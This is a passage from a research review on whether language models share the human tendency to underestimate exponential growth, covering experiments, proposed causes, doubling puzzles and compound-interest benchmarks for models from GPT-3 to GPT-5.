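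A forecast can also be low because the forecaster has good reason to expect growth to end. In the German experiment on American coronavirus cases, an answer far below the number implied by continued doubling would have been nearly right.

Sometimes a model gives a wrong answer because it is answering as an average person would. People underestimate how many others support action on climate change. In *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026), researchers asked four models to estimate what people believe about others' willingness to pay for it, so a good answer had to reproduce the public's mistake. A model asked what a typical American thinks $100 will be worth after 20 periods at 10% should likewise answer about $375, although the correct value is $673. It might also answer this way without being told to, if the question looks like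 part of a survey. Asking for both the correct value and the typical American's estimate helps distinguish this imitation from the bias itself. A model that answers $673 to the first question and $375 to the second can predict the bias but does not have it.

Neglect of uncertainty about the growth rate is harder to recognise, because every step of the calculation can be correct. Suppose a quantity will grow by either 0% or 20% a year for 30 years, with equal chance. The expected growth factor is the average of the two outcomes:

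(1.0^30 + 1.2^30) / 2 ≈ (1 + 237.4) / 2 ≈ 119

Someone who correctly compounds the average rate of 10% gets 17.4, about a seventh of the expected value. The gap arises because the same rate applies in all thirty years. If each year's rate were an independent draw of 0% or 20%, the expected factor would be exactly 1.1^30, or 17.4. When one rate applies throughout, 17.4 is far too low as an estimate of the expected value, but it is a valid median, as is any number between 1 and 237. In a quantile forecast, p25 should be 1 and p75 should be 237, so a forecaster who puts all five quantiles near 17 has ignored the uncertainty.

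People make large errors even when the growth rate varies randomly from period to period. In *Hidden Skewness*, Ensthaler, Nottmeyer and colleagues (2014) used an asset that starts at 10,000 euros and gains 70% or loses 60% each month. After twelve months, its mean value is 17,959 euros, but its median is only 989 euros. In the first round, none of the participants who received only the basic description placed the median between 500 and 2,000 euros, compared with 70% of those who also received a page of worked calculations.

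Ensthaler and colleagues attribute such errors to the same mistake of treating exponential growth as linear. Someone who ignores compounding will also miss the effect of an uncertain rate, because with simple interest over thirty years, equally likely rates of 0% and 20% multiply the starting amount by 4 on average, the same as a known rate of 10%. But a model that compounds perfectly can still neglect uncertainty, so a test must include problems in which the rate is known.

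### What researchers have tested so far

No published study seems to have tested current language models on Levy and Tasoff's questions, or on a similarly full set of questions used to test people's understanding of exponential growth. Some studies have used individual puzzles about doubling, which models may have seen in training.

Large surveys of bias in language models have concentrated on errors other than exponential growth bias. *The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 models for eight other biases, such as anchoring and framing, and found answers consistent with a bias in 17.8% to 57.3% of cases. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 models for 30 biases and found each bias in at least some of them. Human-like errors are evidently common in models, which makes exponential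 growth bias plausible, but the rates for other biases can't show how often it occurs.

The closest study, *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2025), put 16 questions from experiments on people to 12 models, generally 100 times each, and classified the answers as rational, human-like or other. Newer and larger models gave more human-like answers to questions about preferences, such as attitudes to risk, but more rational answers to questions about beliefs, such as probabilities. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten belief questions correctly, while the older Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two. Judging growth is a matter of belief, so these results suggest that newer and larger models would show less exponential growth bias.

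Bini and colleagues also showed some of the models graphs of a randomly fluctuating series and asked for the next values. The smaller models expected deviations from the average to last longer than they did, a mistake people also make, while the larger ones were nearly right. However, this series had no exponential growth to underestimate, and all the models date from 2024 or earlier.

Levy and Tasoff's questions could easily be put to current models. *Money Illusion in Large Language Models* (Ciganovic, Macchitella and Panaccione, 2025) repeated a 1997 survey with six models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. The survey was about money illusion, the tendency to think about sums of money without allowing for inflation. A replication of Levy and Tasoff's study would preferably use new numbers, since their paper may be in the models' training data.

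### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A decisive experiment would start with newly written stated-rate problems for which neglect of compounding predicts specific wrong answers:

| Question | Correct answer | Answer if compounding is ignored |
|---|---|---|
| $100 grows by 10% for 1 period | $110 | $110 |
| $100 grows by 10% per period for 20 periods | $673 | $300 |
| $100 shrinks by 10% per period for 5 periods | $59 | $50 |
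| $100 gains 25% and loses 20% in turn, for 20 periods | $100 | $150 |
| Number of periods until $100 grows to $673 at 10% | 20 | 57 |
| Expected value of $100 after 30 periods at either 0% or 20%, with equal chance | $11,900 | $400 |

A model with the full bias would give the answers in the last column. One that makes random slips would err in both directions, and would also get the first question wrong. An answer of about $1,745 to the last question would indicate that the model compounded the average rate correctly but ignored uncertainty. For most questions, θ measures the error. For the alternating gains and losses, which cancel out, researchers would use the logarithm of the answer divided by the correct value, as Levy and Tasoff did.

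The experiment would also need series generated by known rules for the forecaster to continue. Some would grow exponentially throughout, while others would have a stated probability of a regime change in each period, so that the best possible forecast can be calculated. A forecaster who expects growth to end only when there is good reason would do well on both. Merrill and colleagues' design also includes a linear series with the same kind of crash, which shows whether an error comes from the growth or from the crash.

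*CogBias* (2026), a benchmark for biases in models, presents every problem in two versions, one with the feature that should trigger the bias and one without. For exponential growth, the pair could be the same growth stated as a percentage and as a doubling time. The benchmark's settings make a model give the same answer every time, which makes results reproducible but hides how much the answers would otherwise vary. Repeated sampling would be better for measuring θ, although a hundred answers from one model are not the same as answers from a hundred people.

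People should answer the same questions as the models under the same conditions, because published human results may not carry over to new questions. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) compared people and models on two tasks that can lead them to associate rare behaviour with a smaller group. In both tasks, people showed no significant bias, while most models did. Without the human participants, it would have been easy to describe the models' error as inherited.

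Each model would answer once immediately, once after written reasoning and once with a calculator. If θ is positive only for immediate answers, the model has a biased intuition that may not affect the forecasts it reasons through. If θ is still positive with a calculator, the model is setting up the problem wrongly.

These comparisons can show whether a model's estimates are too low or too high, and under what conditions. To find the cause of the error, researchers would have to train several small models on text that is identical except for the share of growth estimates that are too low. If θ rises with that share, human text can cause the bias, though larger models might learn to calculate correctly from the same text. If a model compounds correctly in all of these tests but still gives low forecasts for AI, those forecasts need another explanation, such as old training data or an assumption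 that progress will slow.

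## The causes of the human error and whether training on text passes them on

Psychologists have proposed several causes of exponential growth bias. A language model could share some of them without copying people's wrong answers, but others come from limits of the human mind that a model may not have. Nobody seems to have directly tested whether current models inherit the bias, so examining its causes is one of the few ways to judge how likely that is.

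The formulas for θ and α can't identify the cause of the error. Schonger and Sele call such formulas "as-if" models, because they predict people's answers without describing how people arrive at them. Two people could both have a θ of 0.4 even if one expects growth in a straight line and the other knows the growth is exponential but can't calculate it.

### An expectation of straight lines

People may expect quantities to change by a constant amount. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, asked 521 people to extend linear and exponential trends in scatterplots. Participants extended the linear trends precisely and with little bias, so people are not bad at extrapolation in general.

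The expectation could come from experience, if most of the relationships that people encounter are roughly linear. Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues explored this idea in *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* by having a language model invent about 10,000 realistic prediction tasks. The model first proposed two related quantities, such as a person's calorie intake and weight, and then supplied matching values for them. About 75% of the relationships were linear, 12% exponential, 7% quadratic and 6% periodic. Most of the lines sloped upwards and passed close to zero.

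The researchers then trained a small neural network on these tasks, and it developed several habits psychologists have observed in people. It learned rising lines better than falling ones, with a mean squared error of 0.53 against 0.93. When it extended a line beyond the range of the examples, its answers were too low, as people's were in an earlier experiment. It also predicted how people extend scatterplots, with about half the squared error of a comparison network whose expectations researchers had designed by hand.

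This is limited evidence about language models because the network that behaved like a person was a separate program. The language model only wrote the exercises and made no forecasts. A model can write few exponential exercises and still continue an exponential series correctly. Also, the comparisons with people's extrapolations used straight lines and quadratic and cubic curves, so they don't show that even the small network underestimates exponential growth as people do.

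The network in the study trained on values that stood for true ones, not human guesses, so it acquired human habits from correct examples. If language models come to expect straight lines in the same way, the argument no longer needs its second premise, that human text contains the error, because accurate text about a mostly linear world would be enough to produce it.

Such an expectation would distort only some forecasts. Adding 2 at each step gives the series 100, 102, 104, 106, 108, and so does growth of 2% per step, after rounding. After a hundred steps, the line reaches 300 and the exponential series reaches 724. In Jagadish and colleagues' mix of relationships, a line is about six times as likely as an exponential curve, so 300 is a sensible guess. But no straight line comes close to fitting the pollution series from 1975 (3, 7, 20, 55, 148). Someone whose only bias was to consider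 lines six times as likely beforehand would give up on a line by the fourth number.

The expectation shouldn't affect answers to a stated-rate problem, because the question gives the rule. It can explain errors with slow or noisy series, but it hardly explains why a third of Levy and Tasoff's participants ignored compounding completely, unless they kept that expectation despite the wording of the question.

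Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-in-context learning in large language models*, tested what GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, expected of an unknown function before it saw any data. Its predictions were strongly biased towards rising functions with positive values. People favour rising functions too. After the researchers showed it example values from two falling, mostly negative functions, GPT-3 expected the next one to fall as well. A few examples in the prompt could therefore override what the model had learned in training. All the functions were linear, however, so the experiment doesn't show whether GPT-3 preferred lines to curves.

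### Compressed perception of large numbers

The difference between 10 and 20 seems larger to most people than the difference between 1,010 and 1,020. *Number Representations in LLMs* (AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues, 2025) summarises the research on this "logarithmic mental number line". Young children and adults with little schooling tend to space numbers logarithmically when they place them along a line. Schooling makes the spacing more even, but the logarithmic pattern persists in estimation and with large numbers.

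Perceiving large numbers as closer together does not necessarily make a person underestimate exponential growth. Such growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so a person who perceived numbers logarithmically and extended the line would be right. Suppose a quantity has gone from 1 to 2, 4, 8 and 16, and a forecaster must predict its value five steps later. The correct answer is 512. The forecaster converts each number into a perceived size, repeats the last perceived increase five times, and converts the result back into a number.

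| Perceived size | Calculation | Forecast | θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The number itself | 16 + 5 × 8 | 56 | 0.64 |
| Its square root | (4 + 5 × 1.17)² | 97 | 0.48 |
| Its logarithm (base 2) | 2^(4 + 5 × 1) | 512 | 0 |

Forecasts improve as the forecaster compresses the numbers more. This fits Hutzler and colleagues' finding that people forecast exponential growth better from a logarithmic axis. Compression could still cause underestimation at the last step, when a person has to turn a vague sense of "very many" back into a number and picks one that is too low. But people also underestimated growth when they watched duckweed fill a pond, with no numbers on the screen, so errors at that step can't be the whole explanation.

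Several studies have looked for the same compression inside language models. A model turns each piece of its input into a vector, a long list of numbers that changes as it passes through the model's layers. AlQuabeh and colleagues recorded six models' vectors for numbers around successive powers of ten. They used principal component analysis to find the direction along which the vectors differ most, then measured the gaps between the powers of ten along it. The spacing is linear if each gap is ten times as wide as the one before, and logarithmic if all gaps are equal. The fitted ratio of each gap to the one before was between 0.54 and 1.33 in all six models, so the spacing was roughly logarithmic or even more compressed. In one model, Llama 3.1 8B, the numbers were barely in order along this direction.

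The result depended on the method. When AlQuabeh and colleagues instead looked for the direction that best predicted the numbers' values, the ratio ranged from 1.15 to 14.87. Zhu and colleagues (2025) had used a similar approach, a linear probe, which estimates a number as a weighted sum of the vector's entries. They concluded that models encode numbers linearly.

Cacioli (2026) argues in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* that the two findings are compatible. A logarithmic curve is almost straight over a short stretch, so a linear probe can recover values from it even though the overall spacing is logarithmic. Cacioli compared the distances between the vectors for 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 with the distances that logarithmic and linear spacing would produce. In a Llama model, the rank correlation was 0.93 to 0.96 for logarithmic spacing and 0.51 to 0.69 for linear.

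Logarithmic spacing inside a model is a poor guide to the model's answers. The two models that Cacioli mainly studied both had it, but only one could tell quantities apart about as well as people do, reliably detecting differences of roughly 20% or more. Both also spaced durations and distances logarithmically, yet they did no better than chance when asked which of two was greater. Cacioli then altered the models' vectors along the direction that encoded size. In early layers, this affected the models' comparisons about four times as much as altering random directions did. In later layers, where the spacing was most clearly logarithmic, it had almost no more effect than a random change.

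A model can also represent a number in more than one way, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it added 36 and 59, so a compressed representation of size doesn't necessarily affect an answer that comes from exact calculation.

The compression may nevertheless come from text. Cacioli counted six million whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 in a collection of web pages and found that a number ten times as large appears about a sixth as often. A system trained on text with more small numbers would benefit from representing them more finely. Here too, the text itself contains no mistake. A model might also favour smaller numbers when its answer is uncertain, because they are more common. That would be a general tendency towards small numbers, not exponential growth bias.

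### Anchoring on the latest value

Another explanation is that people start from the last value they have seen and adjust too little. *Trend Damping* (Harvey and Reimers, 2013) reports that people's forecasts are too low for upward trends and too high for downward ones, as this explanation predicts. The paper also considers that people may adjust their forecasts towards the average of the trends they saw earlier in the experiment, or that they may have adapted to how trends behave in their natural environment. If growth in everyday life usually slows down, a forecast below the trend is sensible.

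The results of Ciccione and colleagues count against anchoring as the main cause. Someone who adjusts too little should also undershoot a straight line, but the participants in their study extended straight lines with little bias. Anchoring may matter more in some tasks than others, since reading a trend off a scatterplot differs from continuing a time series.

Language models show anchoring in the general sense: *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) reviews studies in which numbers given to models shifted their estimates, negotiations and decisions. Confident models resisted the number even when their own answer was wrong, while unsure models were susceptible even when they were accurate. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) adapts the best-known human experiment on anchoring, in which Tversky and Kahneman mentioned an arbitrary number before asking about African countries'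 membership in the United Nations.

The latest value of a growing series is not arbitrary, though, and a good forecast should depend on it. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) distinguishes informative from irrelevant anchors. It measures the pull of each kind by giving a model a high or a low anchor and calculating

index = ln(estimate after high anchor / estimate after low anchor) / ln(high anchor / low anchor)

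Suppose the true value is 100 and the anchors are 150 and 67. If the model answers 110 after the high anchor and 90 after the low one, the index is 0.25. The index should be zero for an irrelevant anchor. But in a series that doubles at every step, doubling the latest value should double the forecast, which gives an index of 1. A forecaster who repeats the latest value also has an index of 1. The index therefore can't show whether a forecaster adjusts too little for growth, and evidence that models anchor on numbers doesn't show that they underestimate a growing series.

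A model could also stay close to the latest value because it expects erratic data. In *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) tested which kinds of function best explained the predictions of three Qwen models and some others. They compared smooth functions, where nearby values reveal the direction of the curve, with rough ones that can turn at any point. The rough functions fitted the predictions better. This was partly an artefact, because rough functions allow a wider range of predictions. Even the predictions of a statistical method designed for smooth functions looked rough by this measure. After a correction, smoother functions fitted better in some cases, but the models' predictions still tended towards functions whose values are related only over short distances.

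For the roughest functions in the study, the best forecast beyond the end of noise-free data has a simple form:

forecast = average + (latest value − average) · e^(−d/ℓ)

Here d is the distance from the last data point, and ℓ, the length scale, sets how far apart two points can be while their values stay closely related. With ℓ = 8 and d = 5, the forecast is 54% as far from the average as the latest value is. A forecaster with this expectation would ignore the direction of a growing series and predict a fall from its latest value. However, the models in the experiment mostly filled in values between points they had seen, so it is unclear whether they would extend a series this way. Akata and colleagues also shifted the models' preference by training them on smooth functions.

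### Limited mental arithmetic

Most people can't work out 1.1^20 in their heads, so they use an easier calculation, such as 20 times 10%. A model that writes out the steps or runs code largely avoids this problem. A model that answers immediately can also get the arithmetic wrong, but its mistakes need not resemble people's. For example, it could recall the answer to a similar problem, and that answer could be too high.

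Cordes and colleagues distinguish conceptual problems from arithmetic ones. One conceptual problem is the complexity of a question. Schonger and Sele asked each of their students to estimate the number of infections with fast growth, the number with slow growth, and the number that slowing the growth would prevent. The third answer should equal the difference between the first two, but only 23% of the students given growth rates, and 15% of those given doubling times, gave exactly the difference between their own estimates. Most of the others gave a smaller number.

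The order of the questions strongly affected the students' answers. In the growth-rate group, students who judged the effect of the measures first gave answers that were about 37% of the difference between their own later estimates of infections with and without the measures. The figure was 69% for students who made those estimates first. In the doubling-time group, it rose from 14% to 81%. Many students evidently didn't split the problem into parts unless the experiment did it for them. Recent models usually split the problem when they reason in writing, so they should be less prone to this part of the error, although they can still get each part wrong.

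Another conceptual cause of the error is misunderstanding how compound growth works. Whether a model shares this misunderstanding depends on the descriptions of compound growth in its training text.

### Precedents from other biases

Bini and colleagues provide the closest precedent for an inherited forecasting error. They simulated series in which each value equals a fraction ρ of the previous value plus a random shock, with 100 series for each of six values of ρ between 0 and 1. The average is zero, and for ρ below 1 the best forecast s steps ahead is ρ^s times the latest value. With ρ = 0.4, that is 40% of the latest value for the next step and 1% five steps ahead. The researchers showed models a chart of 40 values, asked for forecasts, and calculated the ρ that the forecasts implied.

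When forecasting one step ahead, only the smaller models made the human mistake of implying a ρ that was too high, especially when the true ρ was low. When forecasting five steps ahead, the larger models (GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro) made it too. People's forecasts are also more biased at longer horizons.

When Bini and colleagues told the larger models what kind of process had generated the series, the models' one-step forecasts became more biased. The same information had no effect on people in the original experiment.

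The effect of this error on forecasts of exponential growth is also unclear. A ρ that is too high keeps the forecast too close to the latest value. If the models do the same with a growing series, they will underestimate its growth. But the error might instead come from a tendency to assume that recent changes will continue, in which case models would extend growth for too long. The experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities because its series had no trend. The models also had to read the values off a chart.

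Overconfidence is a bias that may be stronger in models than in people. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) gave five models newly generated yes-or-no reasoning problems and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. The models overestimated their accuracy by between 20 percentage points (OpenAI's o1) and 60 (GPT-3.5). On a subset of the problems, human participants got 66% right, about as many as GPT-4o, but overestimated their accuracy by only 4 points on average.

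People's overconfidence also followed a different pattern from the models'. When people were completely certain, they were right 81% of the time, which made them about as overconfident as GPT-4o. But their overconfidence shrank as they became less sure, and when they gave their answer a 50% chance, they were right 54% of the time. For every 10 points that GPT-4o's and o1's stated confidence fell, their accuracy fell by about 25, so these models were most overconfident when they were least sure.

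Copying people could explain why models are overconfident at all, but not this pattern. Sun and colleagues suggest that models cannot detect what is missing from their training data. They also cite a theoretical result from Rambachan and Roth that training data reflecting human bias against a group can make an algorithm less biased against that group. The size of a human bias is therefore a poor guide to its size in a model, so a θ of 0.3 in people is no reason to expect 0.3 in models.

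Models can also show a human bias even when the correct calculation is easy. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) reviews experiments in which models chose between lotteries whose expected values were fairly easy to calculate. Like people, the models gave rare outcomes too much weight when they read a description of the odds and too little when they learned the odds from experience. The paper attributes some biases to models' extreme sensitivity to the human behaviour documented in their training text. A model that can calculate compound growth may therefore not always do so. However, choosing a lottery is partly a matter of taste, while a problem that states the growth rate has one correct answer. Such a problem is closer to Bini and colleagues' questions about beliefs, which newer and larger models answered more rationally.

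### Corrections in the training text

Text about exponential growth gives the correct answer far more often than people do when they guess. Schonger and Sele's article, for example, prints the questions about growing infections with the correct answers and describes the students' low answers as underestimates. It also gives a rule for converting growth rates into doubling times. The article begins with the legend of a ruler who agrees to pay for the game of chess in grains of rice, one for the first square and twice the previous number for each square after it, and then finds that the whole harvest isn't enough. A model trained on this article would encounter the human error only where it is labelled as an error.

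This may be one reason larger models did better on questions about beliefs. Bini and colleagues suspect that more training data and computing power help models identify the statistical facts behind such questions.

Knowing the formula also helps people. Foltice and Langer (2016), in *In Equations We Trust?*, found that participants who knew the formula for compound savings made less biased estimates, even without a calculator. But some applied a version of it to debts that borrowers were paying off, and got amounts well above the original loan. A model could overestimate in the same way, by applying the formula for a familiar type of problem where it doesn't fit.

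Warnings about the bias seem to help less than formulas. Foltice and Langer found in *Exponential Growth Bias Matters* that older university students were more likely than first-year students to have learned about compound interest and were more aware of compound growth, but did not make significantly better estimates.

People also expect exponential growth bias where there is none. Schonger and Sele asked students when the millionth infection would occur. The students typically got it right, but 66% of them believed that most others had overestimated the time. A model trained on many warnings about the bias might likewise raise a forecast that was already high enough, although no study seems to have tested this.

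These corrections mostly concern problems with answers that can be calculated. Text about a real epidemic or a new technology contains forecasts that people made before they knew the outcome, and no formula shows which will be right. A model could therefore learn from text to calculate compound interest correctly but also learn to expect too little or too much growth in a series given without a rule.

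## Compound interest and doubling puzzles given to language models

Recent language models can compound correctly when given the growth rate. OpenAI's 2022 models often did not. On a well-known doubling puzzle, they made the typical human mistake about twice as often as people do. No published test seems to isolate compounding in the newest models. The evidence comes from that puzzle, financial tests in which compound interest is one topic among many, and studies of financial advice.

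### The lily-pad puzzle

A patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a whole lake on day 48. When did it cover half the lake? The answer is day 47, because the patch doubled in size over the last day, but many people say day 24.

Day 24 would be the right answer if the patch grew by the same area every day. A patch that doubles daily still has 24 doublings to go on that day and covers about one 17-millionth of the lake. If the lake measured one square kilometre, the patch would be about the size of a sheet of A4 paper.

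Someone who answers 24 believes that the patch grew twofold between day 24 and day 48, when it grew by a factor of 2^24. This answer implies a θ of 1 − 1/24, or 0.96, far above the 0.61 of the median student in Schonger and Sele's fastest epidemic. People who make this mistake probably see the word "half" and divide 48 by two without trying to estimate the growth.

The puzzle is one of three in the Cognitive Reflection Test, which psychologists use to test whether people check an answer that comes to mind quickly. It is a rather easy test of exponential growth bias, because getting the answer of 47 doesn't require compounding anything. A person or a model could solve it and still badly misjudge thirty days of growth at 26% a day.

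### From GPT-3 to GPT-4

Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022), in *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, gave puzzles of this kind to ten OpenAI models and later extended the study to ChatGPT. The original puzzle and its solution were probably in the models' training data, so the researchers hired freelancers who did not know the hypothesis to write 50 new versions with different numbers and settings. In one, a colony of bats doubles daily and fills a cave in 60 days. In another, a grandmother knits a scarf that doubles in length every week.

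The researchers sorted the answers into correct ones, tempting errors (30 days for the bats) and other errors. They also gave the puzzles to people, and kept the answers of 455 after excluding 45 who admitted to using a language model or other help. Each person got one doubling puzzle.

| Who answered, and how | Correct | Tempting error |
|---|---|---|
| People | 48% | 41% |
| GPT-3 (davinci-003) | 12% | 84% |
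| GPT-3 (davinci-003), told to use algebra | 16% | 52% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 56% | 0% |
| ChatGPT-3.5, told not to explain | 88% | 2% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 100% | 0% |
| ChatGPT-4, told not to explain | 100% | 0% |

The oldest models rarely made the tempting error because they did not understand the question. GPT-1, for example, answered the bat puzzle with "a lot". The error became common only in models that understood the puzzles, and the three largest versions of GPT-3 made it 82% to 92% of the time.

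GPT-3 seems to have done whatever calculation the wording suggested, whether or not the problem involved growth. Its error on growth problems looks inherited because it has the same direction and trigger as the human error, but GPT-3 gave tempting wrong answers just as readily on other problems. In one type, a rice cooker and a food processor cost $200 together, and the food processor costs $40 more than the rice cooker. The rice cooker costs $80, but the tempting answer is $160. davinci-003 gave the tempting answer to all 50 problems of this type.

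A further experiment by Hagendorff and Fabi (2023), in *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models*, supports this reading. When they removed the words "doubles" or "triples" from the puzzles, GPT-3 got 98% right. Without those words, the sensible answer is presumably half or a third of the time, which is the answer GPT-3 had been giving to the original puzzles. If so, the model had mostly not used the information about growth. Many people may not use it either, so we can't tell from the puzzle whether people or GPT-3 misjudge exponential growth when they take it into account.

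The tempting error disappeared between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. According to Hagendorff and colleagues, OpenAI made ChatGPT-3.5 by fine-tuning davinci-003 for chat, and the two models are probably of similar size. The change therefore probably came from post-training, although OpenAI has published too little to confirm this. Further training could evidently override what davinci-003 had absorbed from human text, at least on this puzzle.

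Written reasoning had mixed effects. Telling GPT-3 to use algebra cut the tempting wrong answers from 84% to 52%, but correct answers rose only from 12% to 16% because the model made other mistakes instead. ChatGPT-3.5 wrote out its reasoning by default and got 44% of the puzzles wrong, though none of its errors were the tempting answer. Hagendorff and Fabi attribute such errors to failed calculations. ChatGPT-3.5 did better when the researchers told it to give only a short answer, getting 88% right. ChatGPT-4 made no mistakes either way.

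Rewording the puzzles does not completely solve the problem of memorisation, because the correct answer is always the stated time minus one unit, and a model could learn that rule without learning anything about growth. When Hagendorff and colleagues showed davinci-003 seven solved puzzles before each new one, its accuracy rose from 12% to 92%. They think it likely that the ChatGPT models had seen enough similar puzzles in training to answer them intuitively. Asking how much of the lake the patch covers on day 40 would be a better test, because subtracting one does not give the answer, which is 1/256, or about 0.4%.

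### Compound interest in financial tests

Questions about loans and savings are harder to answer with a memorised trick, because the rate, the period and the terms vary. Michael Roberts, a finance professor at Wharton, gave ChatGPT-3.5 several quizzes designed to measure the public's financial literacy, and it scored far above the average person. One question asked how long a $1,000 debt takes to double at 20% a year, compounded annually. ChatGPT used a common shortcut, dividing 72 by 20, and got 3.6 years, while the exact figure is 3.8.

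ChatGPT failed a question that did not mention compounding. The question compared putting $1,000 into a certificate of deposit at 5% for thirty years with putting it into a savings account at 5% and moving each year's interest to a safe at home. ChatGPT answered that both would produce the same amount. The certificate would grow to $4,322, while the account and safe together would hold $2,500. The safe is equivalent to the mattress in Levy and Tasoff's formula, so the model failed to distinguish full compounding from none. Roberts thinks the model overlooked that the interest in the safe earns nothing. That mistake would make its estimate for the second option too high, whereas a person with exponential growth bias would underestimate the first.

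Later models do well on textbook problems. In *FinChain*, Xie, Orel and colleagues (2025) tested 26 models on 2,900 problems from 58 areas of finance, including compound interest. A program created each problem by filling a template with new numbers, so the models could not have memorised the answers. GPT-5's final answer was within 5% of the correct one on 82% of problems, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did slightly better. Accuracy fell on the problems that needed the most steps. DeepSeek-R1 scored only 29%, while DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 84%. R1 reasons at length, so the limit of 4,096 tokens per answer may have cut off its answers.

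Xie and colleagues do not report a separate score for compound interest. In a sample of 200 questions, they found that GPT-5-mini was usually right and that its mistakes were mainly wrong calculations and wrongly applied financial concepts. They also compared the models' written steps with a reference solution, and GPT-5 scored 67 out of 100. This measure also takes off points for wording that differs from the reference, so the score doesn't mean that a third of the steps were wrong. MBZUAI's *A model can land the right financial answer and botch every step* (2026), an article from the university that led the project, describes models that get a compound-interest problem right even though their written steps skip an exponent or divide a rate by the wrong period. Those steps can't have produced the answer.

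With real loans, a model must also work out which rule applies. A credit card agreement may set one interest rate for purchases, another for cash advances and a third as a penalty, each with its own conditions. Hiray, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Cards, Confusion, Computation, and Consequences*, wrote 1,800 questions about fees, interest and payments based on 27 such agreements. The eleven models tested got 69% to 78% of the answers right to within 5% when they reasoned in writing, and 72% to 79% when they wrote a program to do the calculation.

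The researchers then examined 50 wrong answers from one of the best models, GPT-OSS-120B. An answer could contain more than one kind of error.

| Error | Share of the 50 wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Wrong formula or rule | 70% |
| Missed condition, such as a minimum fee | 54% |
| Unnecessary steps | 18% |
| Calculation error | 14% |
| Misunderstood question | 8% |

If these 50 answers are typical, the model made a calculation error in about 3% of all its answers and used a wrong formula or rule in about 15%. The calculation errors were often mistakes about dates, such as counting the wrong number of days in a month.

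One common formula error was using simple interest where the agreement required compounding. A third of Levy and Tasoff's participants made the same mistake, and it is the best sign in these studies that exponential growth bias might persist in a recent model. But Hiray and colleagues do not say how many of the 35 formula errors were of this kind. Other formula errors included applying the purchase rate to a cash advance and charging interest on a fixed fee, which makes the answer too high. The researchers also analysed which features made a question difficult. They included exponentiation, but the large effects they single out are for other features. For example, questions that required a comparison, such as finding the larger of two fees, had 74% lower odds of a correct answer.

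In an earlier version of the study, Hiray and colleagues listed compounding with exponents among the models' weaknesses and found that answers were less accurate when the models wrote programs. The two versions used different sets of questions, so it is unclear how much of the change in results comes from better models.

Tests like these can also fail to detect that a model ignored compounding when the period is short. A card debt of $1,000 at 24% a year, compounded monthly, grows to $1,268 in a year if the borrower pays nothing. Simple interest gives $1,240, which is 2.2% too low and would count as correct within a 5% margin. Hiray and colleagues also scored the answers with a margin of 0.2%, and accuracy was then between 4 and 9 points lower for each model and method. Ignored compounding could explain some of that gap, but so could rounding or a miscounted day.

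Using programs raised the share of answers within the 5% margin by only 1 to 6 points, probably because a program, like a calculator, can't correct a wrong formula. *Exponential Growth Bias in an Inflationary World* (Foltice, 2025) found significant bias among American adults both with and without calculators.

The models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, and the stronger ones released since then probably make fewer errors.

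### Advice on saving and retirement

Accurate calculation is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to give good advice. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, asked 1,000 American adults to write the questions they would ask a chatbot about spending and investing. They then simulated what would happen to people who followed GPT-5.2's advice every year for the rest of their lives.

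GPT-5.2's advice was mostly sound. If people followed it, virtually everyone over 30 would have sizeable savings, and more than 99% would own shares, mainly through diversified funds. One would not expect this from an adviser who greatly underestimated the return on long-term saving. Choukhmane and colleagues instead faulted GPT-5.2 for relying on simple rules of thumb, and for leading people to cut their spending too sharply after losing a job and to use up too little of their wealth in retirement. The questions were partly responsible, because the advice on spending improved when the researchers used the technical language of their field and supplied full information.

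However, this study provides little evidence about whether the model can calculate compound growth. GPT-5.2 only recommended how much to save and how to invest it in a given year, and the researchers' simulation then calculated the growth. A rule such as "save 15% of your income" can lead to a comfortable retirement even if the adviser who repeats it doesn't know what the money will be worth in forty years.

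A smaller study separates arithmetic from advice more directly. Gies College of Business' *From ChatGPT-3.5 to 4.0* (2026) reports that researchers gave successive versions of ChatGPT the same 21 cases of people with money problems, and a certified financial planner judged the answers. Version 3.5 made basic mathematical mistakes. Version 4.0 made fewer, as did version 5.0, which the researchers tried on only a few of the cases. The planner still considered the advice inadequate. Version 4.0 did not account for the tax on lottery winnings, and its only response to a man who had secretly overcharged his company's customers for 25 years was that this "could be considered embezzlement". These are the judgments of a single planner, but they fit the evidence from credit cards. The arithmetic improved first, and identifying which facts and rules mattered was harder.

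### Whether more reasoning removes biases

A language model that reasons in writing could correct a biased first impression, as people sometimes do through careful thought. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested this for anchoring, framing, loss aversion, escalation of commitment, availability and confirmation bias, but not for exponential growth bias.

The test used 30 business decisions from Malberg and colleagues' collection, each in two versions. Only one version contained a feature that should make no difference, such as an arbitrary number. The bias score is the difference between a model's average answers to the two versions, as a share of the answer scale. It is positive if the feature moved the model in the same direction as it moves people. Kraishan compared reasoning models with similar models that answered without reasoning, and limited reasoning to 0,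 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens.

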